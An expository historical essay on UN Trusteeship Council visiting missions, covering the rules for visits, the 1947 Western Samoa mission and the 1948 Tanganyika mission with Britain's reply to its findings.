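# UN Trusteeship Council visiting missions as on-site inspection

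## Trust territories and the rules for visiting them

After the Second World War the United Nations began supervising eleven trust territories, which were neither independent nor self-governing. A state called the Administering Authority governed each one and answered to the UN for it until the inhabitants reached self-government or independence. The Trusteeship Council, one of the UN's main organs, supervised the territories, and from 1947 it sent visiting missions, usually of four people, to inspect them. A mission toured a territory for some days or weeks, talked to officials and inhabitants, and wrote a report. The Administering Authority could reply in writing. The Council suspended its work on 1 November 1994, a month after Palau, the last trust territory, became independent, according to UNCW's *Trusteeship Council*, a university library guide.

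### Eleven territories and a divided Council

Ten of the eleven trust territories had been mandates of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. After the First World War, the League had let the victors govern former German colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire under its supervision. According to a United Nations yearbook, twelve territories were still under mandate in 1945. All of them became trust territories except Palestine and South-West Africa, which South Africa refused to bring into the new system. The eleventh trust territory was Somaliland, a former Italian colony that Italy governed again from 1950 as Administering Authority, for a fixed term of ten years.

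| Trust territory | Administering Authority | Region | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | East Africa | Independent in 1961, now part of Tanzania |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | East Africa | Independent in 1962 as Rwanda and Burundi |
| Somaliland | Italy | East Africa | Part of the Somali Republic from 1960 |
| British Togoland | United Kingdom | West Africa | Joined the Gold Coast, independent in 1957 as Ghana |
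| French Togoland | France | West Africa | Independent in 1960 as Togo |
| British Cameroons | United Kingdom | West Africa | North joined Nigeria and south joined Cameroon, 1961 |
| French Cameroons | France | West Africa | Independent in 1960 as Cameroon |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Pacific | Independent in 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, with New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Pacific | Independent in 1968 |
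| New Guinea | Australia | Pacific | Independent in 1975 as part of Papua New Guinea |
| Pacific Islands | United States | Pacific | Four separate entities, the last of them Palau in 1994 |

Article 86 of the United Nations Charter gave a Council seat to every member state that administered a trust territory, and to every permanent member of the Security Council that did not. The General Assembly elected enough other members, for three-year terms, to make the numbers of administering and non-administering states equal. According to a United Nations list for 1949, the administering members were Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The non-administering members were China and the Soviet Union, which held permanent seats on the Security Council, and the elected states of Costa Rica, Iraq, Mexico and the Philippines.

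Each member had one vote, and a majority of those voting decided. The Council had six governing and six non-governing members, and a proposal that tied twice was lost. If every member voted, a criticism of one governing state therefore needed the support of at least one other. In 1955, a man from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him, and his request failed on a vote of 6 to 6.

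### What the League had lacked

The League of Nations had supervised its mandates through the Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts who met in Geneva and served as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Each year they read the governing state's report on its territory and questioned the official it sent to explain the report. They also read petitions, but inhabitants had to send theirs through the government they were complaining about. The Commission never visited a mandate, and its members learned most of what they knew about a territory from the state that ran it.

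The Charter's drafters probably added visits because a supervisor who only reads reports has trouble telling a full one from a selective one. The new system kept the annual report and the petition, let petitioners write to the UN directly, and added a right to inspect territories in person. One drawback was that the Council was made up of governments rather than experts, as the Commission had been, and half of those governments administered territories subject to inspection.

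### Visits "at times agreed upon"

Article 87(c) of the Charter is the legal basis of every visiting mission. It allows the General Assembly, and the Council under the Assembly's authority, to provide for periodic visits to the trust territories "at times agreed upon with the administering authority".

When it wrote its rules in 1947, the Council had yet to settle how much control that condition gave the governing state. A preparatory commission had drafted a rule requiring the Council to give at least a month's notice of a visit. The governing state could ask for another date and agree on one with the Council's President. One delegate proposed two months' notice, after which the governing state would consider whether the visit was advisable and send the Council its comments. The Council rejected his amendment and dropped the notice clause, leaving only a duty to arrange periodic visits,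 according to the United Nations study *Article 87*, which covers the Council's practice up to 1954.

The trusteeship agreements, the treaties that placed each territory under the system, also contained rules on visits. In the Tanganyika agreement, Britain undertook to facilitate any periodic visits the Assembly and the Council thought necessary, on dates agreed with Britain. A host could therefore negotiate the date of a mission but had already agreed to accept it. Article 87 has no provision for cases where the two sides cannot agree on a date. This caused no trouble for regular missions in the years to 1954, because the President asked the host's delegate which season suited and they agreed on a time. However, arranging dates this way removed any surprise, since every host knew months ahead when the inspectors would arrive.

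The Council had three sources of information on the territories, which were annual reports, petitions and visits. In its annual report the Administering Authority answered a Council questionnaire on political, economic, social and educational advancement, and it sent a special representative, an official who knew the territory, to answer the Council's questions. Anyone, inside or outside the territory, could petition in writing or orally, and by August 1956 the Council had disposed of 2,624 petitions under its full procedure. Reports and petitions both had weaknesses. For nine of the eleven territories, the Council discussed a report about a year after the period it covered had ended. A mission could accept petitions during its visit, but a copy of each then had to go to the local authorities, so those officials could read the complaint and would often know who had made it.

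### Rules 94 to 99

The Council adopted its rules in April 1947 and amended them over the years. Six of them, Rules 94 to 99, governed visits. Rules 94 to 98 have almost the same wording in the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947) and *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956), but Rule 99, on the mission's report, changed a good deal between the two editions.

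Rule 94 required the Trusteeship Council to provide for periodic visits to every trust territory, including the Pacific Islands, the only strategic area. The Pacific Islands came under the Security Council, and the United States could close areas there for security reasons.

Under rule 95 the Council wrote each mission's terms of reference, which set out what to examine, and could add special instructions. In practice it wrote the terms in general language and reused them from one mission to the next. In 1954 the General Assembly recommended that missions take up particular points about the inhabitants' part in the Council's work and progress towards self-government. The Council did not add these points to the terms of the missions that followed, according to the United Nations' *Article 87*, a supplement that extends the study of the Council's practice to 1956. With such broad terms, a mission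 could examine nearly any subject but had little obligation to examine awkward ones.

Under Rule 96, the Council selected the members of each mission, preferably from among its own delegates, and experts and officials of the local administration could assist them. By custom, the Council first picked four states, two that governed trust territories and two that did not. Each state then named a person, whom the Council confirmed.

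The minutes of the UN Trusteeship Council's *Eighth Session, 317th Meeting* (1951) record how the Council chose the members of that year's mission to East Africa. Iraq's delegate suggested Thailand, New Zealand because it had never served on a mission, and the United States because it had experience of serving on one. He left the Council to choose between Argentina and the Dominican Republic. Each of the two supported the other, and then Argentina withdrew. The Soviet delegate objected to any administering state taking part and asked for a separate vote on New Zealand and the United States. He lost by 11 to 1.

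The Soviet objection had some force, because half of every mission came from states that would themselves receive inspectors and so had a motive to be lenient with one another. But a host could not easily dismiss a criticism as anti-colonial politics when a delegate from another governing state had signed it.

During a visit, members acted only on the Council's instructions and were responsible to it alone, though after the 1948 mission to Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi governments disputed whether members still represented their states. The UN Secretariat provided the staff, who numbered six in 1948, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1949). Henri Laurentie of France, who had chaired the 1948 mission, later told the Council that a mission must itself decide the number and quality of its staff.

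The Council could order special investigations between regular visits when conditions in a territory seemed to call for them, but rule 97 allowed these only "in agreement with the Administering Authority". The Authority's consent was needed only for the date of a periodic visit, but for a special investigation it was needed for the inquiry itself. By 1956 the Council had not appointed any missions under the rule, and France had refused a special mission to Togoland when the Assembly asked for one.

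Under rule 98, the UN paid all of a mission's costs, including travel. A host therefore could not withhold money from a mission, but the General Assembly, which controlled the budget, could. In July 1949 the Secretariat asked the UN Trusteeship Council to decide the size and length of the next Pacific mission immediately and leave the terms of reference for later, because it needed a cost estimate to give the Assembly.

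Changes to Rule 99 between 1947 and 1956 gave visiting missions some of the Council's control over their reports. The 1947 rule required the Secretary-General to send a report promptly to the Administering Authority concerned, and let the Council, where that Authority usually had a vote, publish it in whatever form it thought fit. By 1956, the report generally went to the Administering Authority and all other Council members at the same time, and the mission's four members could authorize its release and choose the date. The Council kept a say over printing the report together with its own comments and those of the Administering Authority.

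### One mission from nomination to resolution

The process for the 1956 mission to the Pacific took about nine months, from November 1955, when the Council set the mission's terms of reference, to August 1956, when the session that considered its reports ended. The Council asked two administering states, the United Kingdom and Belgium, and two non-administering states, Guatemala and India, to nominate one member each. It confirmed all four nominees: Sir John Macpherson of the United Kingdom (chairman), Daniel Massonet of Belgium, José Rolz Bennett of Guatemala and M. E. Chacko of India. The rules on visits did not bar Macpherson from serving, even though the route included Nauru, which Australia governed but for which the United Kingdom was jointly responsible.

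The mission lasted 105 days, between February and May. It spent 35 days in New Guinea, 28 in the Pacific Islands and 13 in Western Samoa, and the other 29 on Nauru, travel and everything else. Its terms of reference called for a report on each territory "as soon as practicable", with any conclusions and recommendations it wished to make. The four members produced four reports.

From that point the stages followed the general practice of the mid-1950s, as the United Nations supplement describes it. Once a mission had adopted a report, the Administering Authority and the other Council members received it immediately. The public received it two to four weeks later, with the mission deciding the exact interval. The Administering Authority could therefore start on its reply before any newspaper had the text. It replied in written observations, which the Council discussed along with the report.

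The Council held the debate at the next session in which it considered an annual report on the territory. For the Pacific mission, this was the session of 7 June to 14 August 1956. A special representative opened with a statement on recent developments, members questioned him, usually over several meetings, and a general discussion followed. He could not vote or take part in the discussion of specific conclusions, but his government's delegate on the Council could do both. A committee then drafted the Council's conclusions on the territory, and the Council adopted them as a chapter of its report to the General Assembly or, for the Pacific Islands, to the Security Council.

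The annual reports then before the Council on New Guinea, Nauru and the Pacific Islands covered events only up to 30 June 1955. Macpherson and his colleagues had visited the territories within the past few months, so on many points they provided the most recent account that did not come from the governing state.

The Council ended the cycle with a resolution on the mission, using nearly the same form each time. It took note of the reports, invited the Administering Authority to consider the mission's conclusions carefully, and decided to print the reports together with the Authority's written observations. This wording placed no obligation on the Authority, but publishing the documents together let readers compare the criticism with the reply.

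The process had taken longer for earlier missions. The first East African mission left Tanganyika on 21 September 1948, and the Trusteeship Council's resolution on its work, *Reports of the United Nations Visiting Mission to East Africa*, is dated 15 July 1949.

### Three regions, three years

The Council never formally decided that a mission should visit each territory every three years. In the body that prepared the first draft rules, a delegate had proposed annual visits to every territory outside the strategic areas, but his colleagues preferred the Charter's vaguer word, "periodic". At the Council's first session, in 1947, a draft resolution would have set the interval at two years. Other delegates answered that the territories fell into three groups, in East Africa, West Africa and the Pacific, and that one mission per group would be cheaper and more convenient. They added that elected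 members served three-year terms. Some delegates wanted no fixed interval until the Council had more experience.

In the end, the Council adopted a budget request that asked the Assembly to fund one mission a year. With three regions to visit, this meant a three-year rotation, which the Council followed in practice, according to the United Nations study of the years to 1954. Missions went to East Africa in 1948, West Africa in 1949 and the Pacific in 1950, then repeated that order. The exceptions came when the Council split a region between two missions. In 1955 it sent one mission to the two Togolands and another to the two Cameroons. In 1959 it sent two to the Pacific, one of them to Western Samoa at New Zealand's request, according to a later United Nations supplement.

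Keeping missions cheap left them less time in each territory. In 1950 the General Assembly asked the Council to consider longer stays and fewer territories for each mission, without making visits less frequent. At the February 1951 meeting, Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium pointed out that this would require more missions, while the Assembly also wanted missions to consist as far as possible of sitting Council delegates, who could not staff more than one a year. The Assembly could have had more missions by giving up delegates as inspectors, but a committee of the Council was not keen on narrower trips anyway. It thought members judged each territory better when they could compare several seen in a row.

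Ryckmans also said that a second mission to a territory should read the first one's report, note what had worried the Council, and concentrate on that instead of starting a general investigation again. This is a sensible way to spend a short stay if the first mission noticed what mattered. If it missed a problem, or the host steered it away from one, a second mission that followed this plan would tend to miss the same problem three years later.

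In 1947, the Council sent a mission to only one territory, Western Samoa. Its rotation of visiting missions began the next year with East Africa.

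## Western Samoa, 1947: a mission the governing state welcomed

In November 1946 the leaders of Western Samoa petitioned the UN for self-government. Five months later New Zealand, which governed them, asked the Council to send people to investigate the petition. This led to the Council's first mission.

### A petition against the trusteeship agreement

In 1946 New Zealand still held Western Samoa under its League of Nations mandate. It submitted a draft trusteeship agreement to the UN on 28 October, and two days later its Administrator, the official who ran the territory, showed the terms to Samoan leaders. New Zealand had no legal duty to consult them, and the United Nations (1947) mission later called the step a gesture of friendliness that lost its force because of its timing. One member of the territory's Legislative Council compared it with 1899, when Germany, Britain and the United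 States partitioned the islands, and with 1919, when Western Samoa passed to New Zealand, both without the Samoans being asked.

At the leaders' insistence, the Administrator called a fono, or council, of representatives from every district. It met on 13 November. The Samoans discussed the draft for four days with no New Zealand officials present, and on 18 November they handed over a petition. The signers included 98 district representatives and the three Fautua, who were the islands' highest titleholders and the Administrator's official advisers. They asked for self-government, with New Zealand as "Protector and Adviser", the role Britain played in Tonga. They also wanted a meeting with US-ruled Eastern Samoa about the division of the islands.

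New Zealand's officials argued for two more days that the agreement was compatible with what the Samoans wanted, but the Samoans would not accept it. The General Assembly approved the agreement on 13 December anyway. The mission thought the signers had misjudged the text, because the agreement made self-government an objective and the mandate had never explicitly promised it. It believed the leaders had seen a choice between independence and foreign domination, when they were being offered gradual progress towards autonomy.

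### What New Zealand asked for

New Zealand proposed the inspection, which the petition's signers had not requested. Its delegate, Sir Carl Berendsen, told the Council on 22 April 1947 that his government would "gladly welcome" a visit that year (UN Trusteeship Council, *Twenty-First Meeting*, 1947). He said the petition raised the question of whether trusteeship over Western Samoa should continue, and that the Council should not express a view until its representatives had inquired in the territory. The Council agreed unanimously.

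Berendsen attached two conditions. The visitors had to stay long enough for a thorough study, because, he said, Samoa had seen plenty of people who came for a week or two and then wrote a book. They also had to be experts in colonial administration, meaning people who had handled "native administration" in the field. He did not count himself as an expert because he had only supervised such people.

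The Council made the visit subject to New Zealand's agreement and invited the New Zealand delegate to join the committee that drafted the terms of reference. It left the choice of inspectors to a committee of the nine members attending the session, including New Zealand. The mission's short instructions were to investigate the petition, stay in the territory long enough to "ascertain all the relevant facts", and report back.

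### Two members from governing states, or one

The Council chose its President, Francis Sayre of the United States; Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium, an honorary governor-general of the Belgian Congo; and Awni Khalidy of Iraq. When Khalidy found he could not go, Sayre replaced him with Eduardo Cruz-Coke, a senator from Chile, which had no seat on the Council. Felix Keesing, an anthropologist at Stanford University, went as expert consultant.

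The choice came up again in July 1948, when the Council was choosing members for its mission to East Africa. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Seventeenth Meeting* (1948), Sayre explained that Cruz-Coke had joined only because too few Council members were available. The Philippine delegate, Carpio, objected that administering states had nevertheless held a majority on the Samoan mission, which he thought contrary to the spirit of the Charter. Sayre replied that the United States had not been an Administering Authority at the time, so only one of the mission's three members had come from an administering state.

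Sayre had a case on the formal point. The statement the mission read out on arriving in Samoa listed the United States among the Council's non-administering members. However, a footnote in the United Nations yearbook shows that the US Navy had been governing the islands that became the Pacific Islands trust territory since at least 1945. The United States also ruled Eastern Samoa, the subject of the petition's third request. The mission announced on arrival that it had no authority to consider that request. This was probably correct, since Eastern Samoa was not a trust territory, but the chairman, as an American, had an apparent conflict of interest.

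The shortage of members explains Cruz-Coke's appointment but not Ryckmans's. Berendsen's condition about expertise may have mattered more for Ryckmans. In 1947 most people with practical experience of running a dependent territory came from the states that had such territories, so a host that asked for experts was in effect asking for people from other administering states.

### Eight weeks in the islands

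Sayre and Ryckmans first spent about a week in Wellington, where they met officials and heard the views of the Prime Minister, Peter Fraser. They were in Samoa from 4 July to 28 August, whereas the 1956 mission had only 13 days there. Two New Zealand officials, one of them Fraser's personal representative, travelled with the mission and remained in Apia, the capital, for most of its stay. Cruz-Coke was in Samoa only from 9 July to 8 August, so he missed nearly all of the last three weeks, when his colleagues made their final inquiries and prepared a draft report.

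For the first two weeks the members heard New Zealand officials, the petitioners, European residents and missionaries, often in private. They made a short trip to Tonga to see the system the petition had mentioned. They then toured the two main islands for ten days by car, boat and canoe and on foot, holding public meetings in the larger villages. Nearly everywhere, speakers backed the petition and their hosts wore the uniform of the Mau, a movement that had refused to cooperate with New Zealand from 1926 to 1936.

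The exception was Falealili, a district of about 2,600 people. Its three representatives had signed the petition, but when the mission arrived they joined other local leaders in saying that self-government should come only after a period of education. Some Samoans said similar things in private, and some witnesses claimed that a large share of the population, perhaps a majority, did not want immediate self-government. The mission was cautious about this testimony because several of these Samoans worked with the administration. But it also saw unanimity in public meetings as weak evidence, because Samoan custom required people who disagreed with a collective decision to keep quiet when leaders announced it. The members could not agree on how many dissenters there were, but they agreed that the opposition was politically negligible and concerned only the timing of self-government.

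The best argument for having sent a mission is that New Zealand, though it could have forwarded the petition with a commentary, could hardly have given the Council a credible account of private dissent from a petition against its own trusteeship agreement.

The mission also asked the leaders what they meant by self-government, which the petition had not defined. In late July they answered with a plan for a Samoan head of state and parliament. The mission reported that news of its visit had strengthened the demand for self-government it was sent to investigate. It said the goal of immediate self-government took shape only after the Samoans learned that a mission was coming and began holding regular meetings.

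### The recommendations beside New Zealand's plan

On 27 August, while the mission was still in Apia, Acting Prime Minister Walter Nash announced a programme of reform in the New Zealand Parliament. The mission adopted the final text of its report in New York on 12 September. The report includes the Samoan leaders' plan and Nash's statement as annexes.

| Matter | Samoan leaders, July | New Zealand, 27 August | Mission, 12 September |
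|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The three Fautua | Administrator, with a Council of State of himself and the three Fautua to advise him | Council of State made up of a New Zealand High Commissioner and the three Fautua |
| Legislature | 41 Samoans and 3 or 4 Europeans | 14 Samoans, 5 Europeans and 6 officials, with the Administrator presiding | Absolute Samoan majority, in a smaller body than the Samoan plan proposed |
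| New Zealand veto | Yes, except on some subjects, with appeal to the UN | Yes | Yes, with every use listed in the annual report |
| Public service | Local board to select people on merit | Independent authority in Samoa | Commission in Samoa with New Zealand and local members |
| Reparation Estates, former German plantations | Return them to Samoa | Keep them and use the profits for Samoa | Keep the cultivated land under New Zealand management and use the profits for Samoa |

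Either the August or the September plan would have been a large change. In the existing Legislative Council, officials outnumbered the four Samoans and two Europeans combined, and people told the mission that the Council's proceedings were "a farce".

The mission concluded that Samoans could not yet run a modern government without outside help. Very few had any secondary education, and those in the administration held only minor posts. The mission nevertheless recommended a big first step toward self-government, arguing that people learn to govern by governing and that "the risks of trouble" were greater "if much is withheld than if much is given". New Zealand would keep control of the constitution, defence, external relations, currency and loans. If the legislature refused a budget, the High Commissioner could spend what was necessary to carry on.

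On some points the mission went further than Nash. It wanted the legislature to choose its own president, whereas Nash's plan had the Administrator presiding. It wanted constitutional recognition for the village councils, which already kept order with only the "tacit tolerance" of the central government. It also wanted to abolish the legal division between "Samoans" and "Europeans" as fast as possible. About 93 per cent of the so-called Europeans had Samoan ancestry, and witnesses complained most insistently about the privileges attached to European status. Nash had left village government and legal status for later discussion.

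The mission did not expect so small a territory to become fully independent in the foreseeable future, but Western Samoa became independent in 1962.

### Who was following whom

In its report, the mission expressed "very great satisfaction" at how closely the two plans matched. They matched because the mission and New Zealand had shared their ideas. New Zealand was considering reforms before the mission arrived and kept the members informed of them. The members held informal meetings at which they told New Zealand's representatives and the Samoan leaders the general trend of their thinking.

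The Council would take up the mission's report in November 1947, the General Assembly would not see the Council's recommendations until September 1948, and New Zealand's Parliament could not act until after that. The mission expected that Samoan leaders would meanwhile hesitate to accept any offer from Wellington, for fear of giving up better terms from the UN. If they kept refusing, relations would sour and nothing would change for two years. So the mission told each side roughly what to expect from the report, and New Zealand made its offer before the report existed.

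It is hard to say whether New Zealand or the mission deserves the credit for the reforms. In a speech printed in the New Zealand Gazette in 1948 as *Governor-General's Address to Parliament*, New Zealand's Governor-General said the mission's conclusions "endorse in large measure my Ministers' proposals". The US representative on the UN Trusteeship Council said the Samoa Amendment Act of 1947, which put the reforms into law, embodied most of the mission's substantial recommendations. Both statements can be true. Nash acknowledged that the mission's members had "greatly helped" his government to examine the position, but he did not describe the plans as they had stood before July, so we cannot tell how much the mission changed them.

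The visit probably had more effect than the report, which mostly followed events. The visit gave the Samoans a reason to turn a general wish into a detailed demand, and New Zealand a reason to announce changes before outsiders did. The new Legislative Assembly opened in 1948, less than two years after the petition.

After examining the mission's report, the Council adopted a resolution on the petition on 5 December 1947. The resolution, *Petition from Leaders and Representatives of Western Samoa* (UN Trusteeship Council, 1947), called for the self-government measures the mission had indicated, and for full self-government as soon as the people were "capable" of it. It set no date and did not specify who would judge whether they were capable. The Council also noted New Zealand's declared policy with satisfaction.

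### Why delegates called it a model

In the General Assembly's 1948 debate on trusteeship, India's representative praised New Zealand's "helpful and liberal attitude" in carrying out many of the mission's recommendations. Cuba's representative called New Zealand's action a "wonderful example" of cooperation. New Zealand's delegate, while complaining of a growing split between administering and non-administering members, said the mission showed the benefits of close cooperation between the Council and the governing states.

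New Zealand deserved the praise. It had invited outsiders, let them stay for eight weeks, and legislated within months. It had also accepted some blunt criticism, including complaints that thirty years of its schooling had failed to produce trained leaders.

Samoa is a much less convincing model for other territories because New Zealand and the mission wanted nearly the same thing before they met. *Western Samoa* (The Press, 1947) reported a September interview in which Sayre said that fundamental changes were needed and that New Zealand was "itself convinced of this". The Samoans, including the petitioners, also wanted New Zealand to stay as protector.

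The mission did not press the Samoan demands that would have required the largest concessions from New Zealand. It advised against immediate full self-government and against breaking up the Reparation Estates, and it did not adopt the proposal to let Samoans appeal to the UN against a veto. Its recommendations on village councils and legal status went beyond New Zealand's plan, but New Zealand had already promised to discuss both subjects, so it could postpone acting on the recommendations without rejecting them. The Council therefore had no evidence from Samoa of how a governing state would respond to a finding it disliked.

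## Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi, 1948: who the inspectors were

Before its first regular mission, to British-run Tanganyika and Belgian-run Ruanda-Urundi, the Council had to decide whether inspectors represented their governments. It debated this through the afternoon of 6 July 1948, nine days before the mission was due to leave.

In March the Council had made Henri Laurentie of France chairman of the mission and given the other three places to China, Costa Rica, and either Australia or New Zealand. Those two agreed that Australia should take the place, and Australia put forward an anthropologist named Chinnery. China's delegate, Lin Mousheng, was willing to go. Costa Rica's candidate, Fournier, had since left the Council.

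### Individuals or delegates

Francis Sayre, the American who had chaired the Samoan mission, told the meeting that members were appointed as individuals and, under rule 96, answered only to the Council. He said a mission's success depended on its members' character and stature, and that governments would lose nothing because they could accept, reject or modify its findings.

His account fitted the rule better than what the Council had done. Under the same rule, the Council was to prefer its own delegates, who took instructions from their governments before the trip and would do so again after it. According to the UN Trusteeship Council record of the meeting, Sayre himself, as President, had asked the delegations who could serve.

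The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, argued that because Article 86 of the Charter made the Council a body of states, its missions had to consist of states' representatives too. He added that the Council had passed rule 96 without Soviet consent. Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium replied that a body of states can appoint an individual. He cited Count Bernadotte, whom the Security Council had made mediator in Palestine without treating him as Sweden's representative.

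That answers the legal argument, but Tsarapkin also had two practical ones. If the Council chose people on personal merit, some states might never get anyone onto a mission. And people disagreed about merit, because a state without trust territories might have a different idea of what "advancement" meant and therefore of who was competent to judge it. The second argument is a good one, since New Zealand's request for experts in Samoa had already shown how a definition of competence could favour people from governing states.

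Awni Khalidy of Iraq agreed with Tsarapkin that any member, however able, would to some degree represent his government. He concluded that non-administering states should have the majority because the mission's job was supervision and inquiry, and he suggested adding a fifth member. Garreau of France saw no need for one, because a mission took no votes and anyone who disagreed could write a minority report. Forsyth of Australia said the Council had settled on four members after hearing that the Tanganyika administration would struggle to make arrangements for more. That difficulty had therefore also ruled out the easiest way to give non-administering states a majority.

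If members did act for their governments, Khalidy's conclusion was reasonable. Garreau's answer was incomplete, because four people who want to sign one report must agree on its wording, and two of them can keep a sentence out without a vote. But Britain and Belgium would have found a 3-to-2 mission easier to dismiss.

Reid of New Zealand sought a compromise in which the Council would appoint specially qualified people who would represent their governments but be entirely responsible to the Council. He did not explain what members should do if their government and the Council disagreed. Still, his version fits the mission that left for Africa better than Sayre's or Tsarapkin's does.

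The discussion of the Costa Rican place showed that the Council had not settled whether it was appointing individuals or government representatives. Sayre had proposed Cañas, who was only filling in on the Council until Costa Rica's new delegate arrived. Asked whether he would go, Cañas said that a representative of Costa Rica could go but that he himself could not. Ryckmans had just defended personal appointments, but he then said that Fournier had been nominated as Costa Rica's representative, so Costa Rica could name a substitute. He also moved that the Council approve the nominations "made by the Governments" of China and Australia. Sayre would not accept the wording, because the Council's task was to appoint individuals, and Ryckmans withdrew it.

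The Council refused by 5 votes to 2 to postpone the matter for two days, and needed a second ballot to decide to meet in private. In the private session it approved Lin by 9 votes to none and Chinnery by 9 to none with two abstentions. Both administering powers took part, as Sir Alan Burns of the United Kingdom was President that day and Ryckmans spoke for Belgium. A Costa Rican later joined Lin and Chinnery.

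### An expert from New Guinea

Forsyth presented Chinnery as the kind of person who could make a "thorough and expert" examination. Chinnery had served in the Australian administration of New Guinea, headed the Native Affairs Division of Australia's Department of the Interior, and appeared before the League's Permanent Mandates Commission. He had also chaired the committee that drafted the Council's provisional questionnaire for annual reports.

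This experience was useful for an inspector. Someone who has administered villages knows which questions a district officer would rather avoid, and how an accurate annual report can still leave out a good deal. What the four already knew mattered because none of them could get to know Tanganyika well in a few weeks.

The same career gave Chinnery a conflict of interest. New Guinea was also subject to inspection, and a mission visited it in 1950. If he helped set a standard in Tanganyika on land, schools or seats in the legislature, inspectors could apply it to his own former administration and to the government that had nominated him. He had also spent years in an administration that had to explain itself to supervisors. Even an honest official who has worked with too little money and staff will tend to accept shortage as an explanation from another official.

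The report that he and Laurentie signed does not seem written to protect a fellow governing state. It recommended curbing European settlement, and Lord Rennell told the House of Lords he was surprised that a chairman with Laurentie's administrative experience had signed it. This is some evidence against Tsarapkin's suspicion, though it cannot show what the members left out to reach agreement.

### What the mission reported

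The United Nations' *Report of the Visiting Mission to the Trust Territory of Tanganyika* (1948) is dated 8 November and is 218 pages long. Its fullest public discussion in Britain was in the House of Lords on 11 May 1949 (Hansard, 1949). Lord Faringdon, a Labour peer who had visited the territory, opened the debate by going through the mission's findings. He thought the tone was friendly. The mission praised the administrative and technical staff, and the freedom with which people expressed political opinions.

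The mission noted that few Africans sat on the Legislative Council, the territory's law-making body, and that none had been elected. It agreed with those who considered the African members unrepresentative, and it proposed elections as the remedy. It also suggested making Swahili the Council's second language, and wanted district and provincial councils to bring Africans and other communities together. Its sharpest remark, as Lord Tweedsmuir quoted it in the same debate in Hansard (1949), was that the government was definite about its next steps and less sure of the ones after that, with "an apparent void" between those and the ultimate goal of self-government.

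Land caused the most trouble. The mission counted 6,334,000 acres under cultivation in Tanganyika, of which 1,846,278 had been "alienated", or granted to non-Africans. That is about 29 per cent. It recommended three things:

- Church missions should return land they did not directly need for churches, schools, hospitals and the like.
- European settlement should stay at the "barest minimum" consistent with the territory's development and African interests.
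- Former German estates should pass to African ownership, preferably as cooperatives, with non-African managers staying on where necessary until Africans had the training to replace them.

The mission also found wages much too low. It wanted a minimum wage law and encouragement for trade unions, and it was uneasy that a worker who broke his contract could face criminal penalties. The Sisal Growers' Association arranged visits to some estates that grew sisal, a fibre crop, and the mission found the workers' housing there admirable. On another estate, which it visited without such arrangements, it found labour conditions deplorable. It allowed that the company there might have held back because the estate was former enemy property with uncertain title. This was only one estate, but Faringdon told the Lords that conditions he had seen on some estates were "worse than deplorable".

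The mission spent 32 pages on the arrangement under which Tanganyika shared railways, customs, posts and other services with Kenya and Uganda. An East Africa High Commission ran these services from Nairobi, in Kenya. The mission reported that Africans and Indians in Tanganyika strongly disliked the arrangement, and that some of them feared domination by Kenya. It saw advantages in some of the common services but made no clear recommendation on the arrangement as a whole.

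### The British reply

The Colonial Secretary, Arthur Creech Jones, had already told the Commons on 2 March 1949 that Britain must oppose a number of the recommendations (Hansard, 1949). One MP spoke of "indignation" in East Africa over the advice on settlers. Oliver Stanley, for the opposition, doubted the value of short visits by people who, in many cases, had no previous knowledge of such problems, though this criticism applied least to Chinnery and Laurentie.

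Britain sent its formal reply, *Report of United Nations Visiting Mission to East Africa on Tanganyika* (1949), to the UN on 10 May. The foreword refers to conclusions reached "after a necessarily brief visit". According to the foreword, Tanganyika had 120 tribes and a scattered population, and nobody could get more than a very general impression in the time. Tweedsmuir put the stay at six weeks.

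Much of Britain's reply confirmed the mission's work. Britain called the factual material on general administration "generally correct" and that on local African government "substantially correct", and considered the account of agriculture fair. Many of its corrections were small. The mission had repeated a claim that cotton growers could have received fifty cents a pound without a levy, and Britain corrected the figure to forty. The mission also wrote of "many" European settlers around Kilimanjaro, but Britain replied that the whole district had 753 Europeans, including officials, missionaries and children.

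Two other corrections reflect on the host as much as on the inspectors. The mission gave the African population as about 6 million, and a new census put it at just over 7 million. But the 6 million was the government's own estimate, which officials had made by multiplying the number of registered taxpayers by 3.5, a ratio from the 1931 census. Britain also objected to the statement that Tanganyika had been on a "care and maintenance" basis between the wars. Faringdon told the Lords that members of the administration had often used that phrase to him.

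Britain's correction on land was serious, and its arithmetic was right. The 1,846,278 acres included all the land available to non-African farmers, but the remaining 4,487,722 included only the land Africans had under crops in 1948. African farmers shifted their fields each year, so this was a fraction of the land open to them. After subtracting forests, towns, mines and other unsuitable land, Britain put the area available for agriculture at 123 million acres. Lord Hailey, who had studied Tanganyika district by district the year before, told the Lords that alienated land was less than 2 per cent of this.

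However, Britain calculated its own percentage from a generous total, as much of the 123 million acres had no water or was infested with tsetse fly, which carries disease to people and cattle. A territory-wide percentage also does not show how severe the shortage was in particular places. Hailey conceded that German land grants had put a "ring fence" round some areas near Kilimanjaro, leaving one of the most active peoples of the territory little room to expand. Britain acknowledged that excessive alienation had worsened shortages in certain areas, though it argued that returning all the alienated land would only be a palliative. So the mission had good evidence of a local problem, but used a bad figure to support a general rule.

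Britain was also right that the mission had been careless with some witnesses. Africans in Shinyanga township had complained about the limited powers of "their Native Authority", the local African government, but the township was not under one. Hailey added that the mission had repeated complaints about labour recruiting from a clerks' association in Arusha, where no recruiting took place. It had also quoted chiefs in Sukumaland on the loss of land to settlers, although the government had never alienated any there.

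The more general charge, that the mission had listened too much to an educated and vocal minority, is harder to accept. Britain claimed that longer conversations with other Africans would have corrected the mission's impression. But it also maintained that most Africans in Tanganyika could not yet understand full political responsibility or form an informed view of the link with Kenya, and if so, talking to them for longer could hardly have helped. The government could also use this argument to discount anyone who did hold a definite opinion, since holding one made him unrepresentative.

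In its reply, Britain came close to conceding the mission's point about the pace of political change. It rejected the word "void", but said that reform of tribal councils was the most it could usefully plan for, and that it would plan later stages once the present objectives were in sight. Tweedsmuir said more directly that a dated plan for independence would be "at the best a sham and at the worst a deception". These are arguments against having a long-term plan, whereas the mission had observed only that there was none. The 1954 mission raised the lack of a plan again.

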